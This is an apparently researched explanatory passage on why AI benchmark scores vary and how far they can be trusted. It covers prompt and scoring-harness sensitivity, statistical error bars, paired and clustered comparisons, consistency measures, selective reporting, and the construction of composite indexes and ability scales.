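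Which model scored higher could also depend on the format. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, and people removed the faulty versions, leaving roughly 200 per task. They then ranked up to 16 open models under each wording. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The order of the models was strongly consistent across wordings on only two of the 25 tasks. Some of the inconsistency must be chance, since each wording was tested on only 100 items, but the differences between wordings were statistically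 significant on 21 tasks.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran eleven models on MMLU and found that changing the option symbols, the position of the right answer or the scoring method moved models by up to eight places on the leaderboard. In a separate test on three subjects, they rewrote options that depend on the order, such as "all of the above", and then shuffled the options. Yi-6B dropped from 41.3% to 33.0% and from third place to ninth, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose from 31.6% to 37.6%. The top two models kept their places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that Yi-6B had learned the benchmark's style, but could not check because its training data is not public. The test was also small, since it covered only three subjects.

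### When a right answer counts as wrong

A harness sometimes marks a correct answer wrong. If the correct option is B and the harness takes the first character of a reply as the answer, it accepts "B" but rejects "The answer is B". It also records a reply that opens with "A common mistake is..." as option A. The prompt template affects how the model phrases its reply, so a fault in answer extraction can look like sensitivity to the prompt.

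Karmakar and Chatterjee found a fault in their own scoring code, which accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, their five main models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% with ordinary templates. When the template asked for reasoning before the answer, the same models scored between 9.8% and 19.8%. Changing only the scoring rule removed most of the drop.

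Scores far below the rate for guessing can signal such faults. In the same study, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 91.6 points on the film reviews, so its worst score was at most 8.4% on a task with two possible answers. The code probably could not read many of its replies.

Errors like these also affect published benchmarks and recent models. In September 2026, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, reported an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They ran ten models under each benchmark's own procedure and then under a uniform one. The uniform procedure left the questions and answer keys alone and standardised nine settings as far as each benchmark allowed:

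- the prompt template and the chat formatting around it
- the randomness of the output, the maximum length of a reply and the strings at which generation stops
- the rules for extracting and scoring answers, and whether unreadable replies count in the total
- the method of combining scores

Eight benchmarks with nine settings each gave 72 choices to reproduce, and the benchmarks' documentation was insufficient for 44 of them. Some of the resulting errors were very large.

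| Benchmark | Model | Cause | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | Generation stopped at the first line break, during the model's reasoning | 0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench | Primus-Merged | The rule required an exact match, not just a right beginning | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| SecEval | GPT-5.4 | A five-token limit, below the provider's minimum, made every request fail | 0.3% | 81.4% |
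| CTI-Bench (one task) | Gemma-4 | Unreadable replies did not count in the total | 100% | 0.2% |

The program mistook stray letters in the error messages for answers, which gave GPT-5.4 its original score of 0.3%. Gemma-4 got a perfect score because only two of its 1,000 replies were readable and both were correct. It scored 70.9% on the same task once the uniform procedure had changed the other settings as well.

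Under the uniform procedure, every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one of the benchmarks, nine of the ten in all. Berriche and colleagues compared the old and new rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The correlation ranged from 0.73 on CyberMetric to −0.47 on the computer-security part of MMLU, with SecEval at 0.03. On the MMLU test, all four models built specially for cybersecurity fell three to seven places, so a buyer who chose one for its rank may have been misled.

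The new rankings are not necessarily correct. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options. When it read a written answer instead, the order reversed, with Gemma-4 at 45.7% and Qwen3.6 at 85.9%. Berriche and colleagues regard both methods as defensible. Their uniform procedure also changed many settings at once, so the changes in rank do not isolate the effect of the prompt.

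### How much sensitivity remains

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such large extraction errors may explain some of the early findings about prompts. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared the usual rigid scoring with an AI judge that decided whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

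The argument fits part of the earlier work, such as that of Mizrahi and colleagues, who accepted only exact matches on many of their tasks. But the experiment changed how the models answered multiple-choice tests as well as how they were graded. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read written replies. The rankings also remained unstable on at least one test, GPQA Diamond, where the correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

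The human graders also found more variation than the averages show. Gemma-2 was right with all twelve templates or wrong with all twelve on only 52% of a sample of GPQA Diamond questions. Across samples from all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. The models ran without randomness, so the mixed results on the remaining questions must have come from the change of template. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, which makes a model's overall score steadier than its individual answers.

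Epoch AI found that four common software libraries use different prompt templates for GPQA Diamond. One ends with "Let's think step by step", another puts the instruction after the question, and two ask for the answer on the last line in a fixed form. The libraries' default randomness settings also differ. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and randomness settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, chance could produce that spread, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. A real effect of a few points could still have gone undetected.

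*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts. One just asked the question, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one demanded only a letter. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. A better prompt could hardly have raised such high scores, but a worse one could have lowered them considerably. The two small models, which scored only about 60%, also moved by no more than 1.5 points.

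Shuffling the answer options had equally little effect on the scores. GPT-5's result changed on 5 questions. The smallest model's result changed on 308, but 150 went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, so its score barely moved. Many of those changes would probably have happened without the shuffling, because the model often gave different answers to the same prompt.

*CombEval* (2026) measures how often a model solves both of two equivalent versions of a counting problem, which reveals changes that averages hide. For weaker models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, this share was clearly lower than the score on either version alone. For GPT-5.5, it was only 0.76% lower than the score on the original version.

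Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach a less reassuring conclusion in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded the largest drop in score that each kind of alteration caused. The drops in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks, were as follows.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
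|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical change and are partly due to chance. The first column also does little to explain why published scores differ, since evaluators don't normally add typos to a benchmark. It is more relevant to people who want to know how well a model handles carelessly typed questions. Stray characters and paraphrases are closer to the differences between real templates, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than two points with these changes.

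GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing in Romanou and colleagues' study, but its score varied by only 0.2 points across Ku's prompts. The two studies used different tests, but they also differed in how much the model reasoned, and Romanou and colleagues had set reasoning to the minimum. Reasoning may therefore protect a model against changes of wording. It seems to help less against typos, missing words and extra spaces. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from these errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

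For current reasoning models on question-and-answer tests, switching from one sensible template to another probably changes the score by a point or two, which can reorder models that are nearly tied. The scores of small models, and of large ones with reasoning switched off, can change much more. Faults in the test software can give even a strong model a very low score, such as GPT-5.4's 0.3%.

### What the remedies cost

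The most direct remedy is to test with many templates and report the average, but using 100 templates on MMLU's 14,042 questions would need 1.4 million replies. Choosing a template at random for each question needs only as many replies as an ordinary test. Even a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the average, though it doesn't show how much the score varies between templates. Mizrahi and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models and repeated the run 20 times.

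For someone building a product, who can pick one template and keep it, the best score may be more relevant than the average. On a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with its best instruction but 17% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen template on new items, because the best of many results is partly luck. The best template also often differs between models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of datasets. Giving every model the same template may therefore favour some of them.

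Other methods estimate the range of scores without running every combination. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, tests formats on small batches of items, giving more batches first to the formats that look best and then to those that look worst. For 320 formats and 2,500 items, it came within two points of the true spread using 5% of the 800,000 possible runs. With GPT-3.5, this cost less than $10 per task on average. PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates the whole distribution of scores over 100 or more templates from a limited number of runs. An evaluator can then report a median or a low percentile instead of a single score.

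None of this helps if the program extracts the wrong answers from the replies. Grading by meaning avoids that problem, but it needs a second model to read every reply, and AI judges also make errors. They seem dependable on these simple marking tasks, as a second judge agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts in the cybersecurity audit. Well-written rules can do as well when answers have a formal structure. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent algebraic expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Such programs take time to write but cost almost nothing to run. Berriche and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw replies, so that evaluators who find a faulty extraction rule can rescore them without paying to run the models again.

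## How much of a difference between two scores is chance

Even if evaluators agree on the prompt, the scoring rule and the scaffold, a benchmark score depends partly on chance. The benchmark's creators could have written other questions, easier or harder for a given model, and the model might answer the same question differently on another run. A score of 77% on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 difficult science questions, is therefore an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value.

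Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar ones. Suppose a model would get a share p of the pool right. Its mark on a randomly drawn question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the variance of that mark is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

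standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed score in its place. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3.0 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% interval is 77% plus or minus 5.9 points, or roughly 71% to 83%. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

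### Two models, one set of questions

If two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than either model's own standard error. But models usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so a test with unusually hard questions lowers both scores and changes the gap little. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the models' scores on each question.

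Suppose two models take GPQA Diamond with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 132 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 36 |

A scores 76.8% and B scores 71.7% on the same 198 questions, a gap of 5.1 points. Subtracting B's mark from A's on each question gives +1 on 20 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 168. The variance of these differences is 30/198 − (10/198)², or about 0.149, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.149/198), about 2.7 points. The formula for two separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 4.4 points.

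The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.3 to 10.4 points. It includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant, even though A alone solved twice as many questions as B alone. If B had solved only 8 questions that A missed, the paired interval would run from 0.9 to 11.2 and exclude zero, but the unpaired interval would still include it, running from −2.6 to 14.7. The two models' separate intervals would also overlap widely, so checking whether error bars overlap is a poor way to judge a gap.

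The paired comparison needs no extra runs, but it does need both models' results on each question, or at least the correlation between those results. Since two published totals don't provide this, Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models.

Miller's example compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has 2,500 school mathematics questions. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant in a paired analysis, even though a reader counting wins would choose Dreadnought.

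### Related questions and repeated runs

Dreadnought's lead on MGSM fails the significance test despite the benchmark's 2,500 questions, because those questions are 250 problems, each translated into several languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Thai too, so the translations add less information than new problems would. Reading tests that ask several questions about one passage have the same structure.

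The simple formula assumes independent questions and gives too small an error for such clusters. The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term to the simple one:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If the marks within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the marks are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

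| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Clustering triples the standard error on DROP, so its 9,622 questions are only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models is one of the few to include confidence intervals, but Miller concludes that they are probably too narrow for reading tests.

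Repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. Running GPQA Diamond ten times produces 1,980 answers, but still to only 198 questions. The variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, W is the average variance between answers to the same question, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Anthropic's 25 runs of SWE-bench Verified for Opus 4.6 could therefore remove most of the noise between runs, but none of the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks.

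Some evaluators switch off the randomness in a model's output to get the same score every time. Miller advises against this. In the same example, if the questions are true-or-false, the model will always get a question right if its chance of success was 51%, and always get it wrong if its chance was 49%. V rises from 1/12 to 1/4, the total variance of a single random run, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. Switching off randomness can also bias the score. In another of Miller's examples, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

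Miller uses the same formulas to calculate that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That assumes a paired comparison and no randomness between runs. With such randomness, on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference an evaluator would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run of each model and about 7.5 points with ten. GPQA Diamond is therefore too small to reliably separate models only a few points apart.

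### Very small tests

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve. The average may not follow one if there are few marks or the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

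Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true accuracy they had chosen. On tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed marks, were also too narrow. Miller's correction did not fix the problem on small tests with clustered questions.

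Bowyer and colleagues recommend two simple replacements. One is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that allows for small samples. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c right answers out of n, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 right answers out of 20, both methods put the lower end at about 84%.

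For the GPQA Diamond score of 77%, the Wilson interval runs from 70.7% to 82.3%, only about half a point lower at each end than the usual interval. The choice of interval matters more for separate scores on physics, chemistry and biology, and for small tests such as AIME, with 15 problems, or MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions. Bowyer and colleagues expect small tests to become more common, because hard questions with carefully checked answers are expensive to write.

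### This test, or all questions like it

Evaluators do not always say whether a score describes a model's performance on one fixed set of questions or on that kind of question in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in it.

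Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but very different errors. The estimate of benchmark accuracy varies only because the model's answers vary, so its variance is W/K divided by n, and enough runs can make it almost exact. For generalised accuracy, the error also includes V, which comes from the chance selection of questions for the test. With Miller's values of V and W and ten runs of a 198-question test, the standard error is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 points for generalised accuracy. A lead of 3 points could therefore be significant for this set of questions without showing that the model is better at such questions in general. Claims that one model is better at science are about generalised accuracy, so they should be judged using the larger standard error.

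Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other fields already use widely. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates them together with the abilities. If its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals than averaging the marks. It also identifies unusually hard questions, which can help evaluators find faulty ones.

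NIST's *New Report* summarises a test of statistical methods for estimating accuracy, using 22 leading language models and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA Diamond. For generalised accuracy, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

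The chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for the models than the physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, results varied more between attempts at the same question. Adding new questions would therefore do more to make the table score precise, while repeating runs would do more for the argument score.

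The intervals for generalised accuracy depend on the assumption that the test is a random sample of some wider pool. Experts wrote GPQA's questions rather than drawing them at random from all difficult science questions, so the intervals do not account for the kinds of question those experts would never have written. The calculated error is best read as a minimum, because it also leaves out the effect of changing the prompt template, which can move scores on this test.

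Most published benchmark scores come without any estimate of their uncertainty. In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, although the voting site Arena already published intervals with its ratings. Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that benchmark results rarely come with a measure of uncertainty. The software that runs benchmarks may be part of the reason, since fewer than a quarter of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined calculate one.

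### Right on average or right every time

Repeated runs can also show whether a model succeeds consistently, which an average hides. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one does.) Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks repeatedly. Agent C has an 85% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while agent D always solves the same 80 and never solves the other 20.

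| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 85% | 80% |
| All four attempts right (pass^4) | 52% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.49 | 1 |

Agent C leads on average success but trails on the other two measures. D may be more useful in practice, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, whereas C could fail on any task.

The last row uses outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every task is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs.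 With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance moves the observed share of successes away from one half.

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Their overall reliability score combines three things:

- consistency in outcomes, in the steps taken and in the cost
- robustness to tool failures, rearranged data and reworded instructions
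- predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results

This score improved much less than accuracy did over two years of model releases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier, 14-model version of the study, adds that a model can be more accurate than its predecessor but less consistent.

Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests. The comment reports that wrong answer keys in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability improved for almost every agent.

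Google DeepMind applied a stricter version of pass^k to easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 right answers.

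The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% under the stricter rule. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists scores for individual models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right and answered 92.4% of families perfectly. Gemini 4 Carbon, also in the top five, was at most about two points lower on single attempts but answered 80.5% of families perfectly, about 12 points lower.

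Astra's results are steadier than its average would suggest. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It actually did so in 92.4%, so most of its errors were concentrated in a few families, as agent D's are. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images.

Chance matters here too, because there are only 136 families. Treating each family as a single item gives Astra's score a standard error of up to 2.3 points. DeepMind allowed for the clustering by resampling whole families 10,000 times to calculate its intervals (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the 12-point gap between Astra and Carbon.

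The stricter rule widened the gaps but did not change the order of the leading models. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports the same order for model families.

These scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because DeepMind kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Two of those models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. The selection may have favoured OpenAI, since questions that only its models failed had fewer chances of being included. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on the original questions in a single attempt.

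## Comparing models that were tested on different benchmarks

Two models often have few benchmark results in common, because developers choose which tests to run and which scores to publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so more than 80% of it is empty, even though the paper excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

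Choosing their own benchmarks also lets developers make their models look better without publishing anything false. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each scores higher on five of ten benchmarks. Each developer can publish only the five on which its own model scores higher. Both tables are accurate, but they have no benchmark in common, and each makes its developer's model look like the better one.

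Developers report especially few results on safety and responsibility benchmarks. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), noted in 2024 and again in 2025 that developers test general abilities much more consistently than fairness, security or truthfulness. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, finds the same gap. Almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. But when the chapter's researchers looked for results from seven prominent models on nine responsibility benchmarks, they found none for most combinations of model and benchmark. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had one on StrongREJECT, a security test.

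Despite the blanks, the laboratories do run internal safety tests, but they seldom publish results on benchmarks that other developers also use. Outside evaluators add few safety results because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics. The lack of shared results is partly understandable, since a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. That reason is less convincing for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which apply to most models in much the same way.

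### Combining tests into an index

A single evaluator can avoid gaps by running the same tests on every model and averaging the results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, does this for its Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has four categories worth 25% each. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the tests and weights.

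| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete long office projects | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
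| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research work on a command line | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

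Terminal-Bench-Science and AA-Omniscience have the same weight, so one of the 70 science tasks counts about 43 times as much as one of the 3,000 factual questions. There is no neutral way to set such weights, and they can decide which model comes first. Take two models and two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average at 50/50 | Average at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 66 |
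| Model B | 80 | 58 | 69 | 66.8 |

A leads B by 10 points on the first test and trails by 8 on the second. If the first test has weight w, A's overall lead is 10w − 8(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above about 44%. If A had won both tests, no choice of weights could have put B ahead.

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Astra was ahead on the two science tests by 4 and 11 points, so raising the weight of science from 25% to around 35% would have brought it level. That figure is rough because the published scores are rounded and Astra's physics score came from a different effort setting. Chance could also explain the one-point lead. Opus 5.5's score of 59% on 70 tasks has a standard error of up to 5.9 points, which alone contributes as much as 0.9 points of error to its index score. The index also leaves out price. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at about an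 eighth of Opus 5.5's cost per task.

### What happened when the index changed

Artificial Analysis has to replace tests as they become too easy for models, and in autumn 2026 it did so three times in under eight weeks. On 4 September it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Three days later, according to its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and updated Terminal-Bench. In version 5 of the index, it then removed three more tests, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised three others. Tests with secret items or answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them.

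The revision made open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear further behind. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Some of the wider gap comes from harder tests, which spread all models further apart. For physics, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both would also have solved the 30 removed questions, the gap on all 70 would be 15 points.

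Comparing a model with itself at different effort settings gives a rough idea of how much the scale stretched. The difference between scores at the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The open-weight gap grew fourfold, so stretching probably explains only part of that increase. The new selection also gives more weight to work that open-weight models do badly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, Kimi scored 34% and Astra 63%.

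Because the tests changed, the two index gaps cannot show whether open-weight developers fell behind in those weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the field knows much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the strongest models.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Six different models lead the nine tests in version 5. This variety is useful, because a test that ranked the models exactly as the others do would add little. But it also makes the overall ranking depend on which tests are included. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that the more differently an existing benchmark's tasks ranked models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered.

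Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids combining different scoring scales, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three tests and B beats A on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If two more models, C and D, come last on the first two tests and finish between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

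Zhang and Hardt compare ranking models across several tests to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, applies to rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates. If such a rule always places one candidate above another when every voter does, and if the order of two candidates never depends on how voters rank the others, then the rule must always follow one particular voter. A benchmark that met these conditions would let one test decide the whole ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to an index that averages scores, because averaging uses more than the rankings, but such an index needs weights and a common scale.

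### Putting models on one scale

An index of this kind cannot score a model that has skipped some of its tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) can, because it estimates each model's ability from whatever results exist. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method. They give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assume that

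expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same logistic curve as in Keller and colleagues' formula for single questions, with a slope added. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability.

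The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests. In this invented example, A and B share no test, but model L took both:

| | Test X | Test Z |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | |
| Model L | 50% | 27% |
| Model B | | 62% |

If the difficulty of X is set to 0 and both slopes to 1, L's score of 50% on X gives it an ability of 0, and A's 73% gives it an ability of 1. L scores 27% on Z, so Z's difficulty is one unit above L's ability, at 1. B scores 62% on Z, so its ability is half a unit above Z's difficulty, at 1.5. B's estimated ability is therefore higher than A's, even though its published percentage is lower.

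In practice the slopes are unknown too, so linking Z to X requires at least two models that differ in ability and took both tests. More such models help because each one's scores contain error. For example, if L had scored 32% on Z, B's estimated ability would be about 1.25 instead of 1.5. Ho and colleagues fit all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual scores. They also have to fix a unit and a zero point, since adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to set both.

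On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

Ho and colleagues checked the scale against METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The scale's ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that combining tests gives a better general measure than a typical single test.

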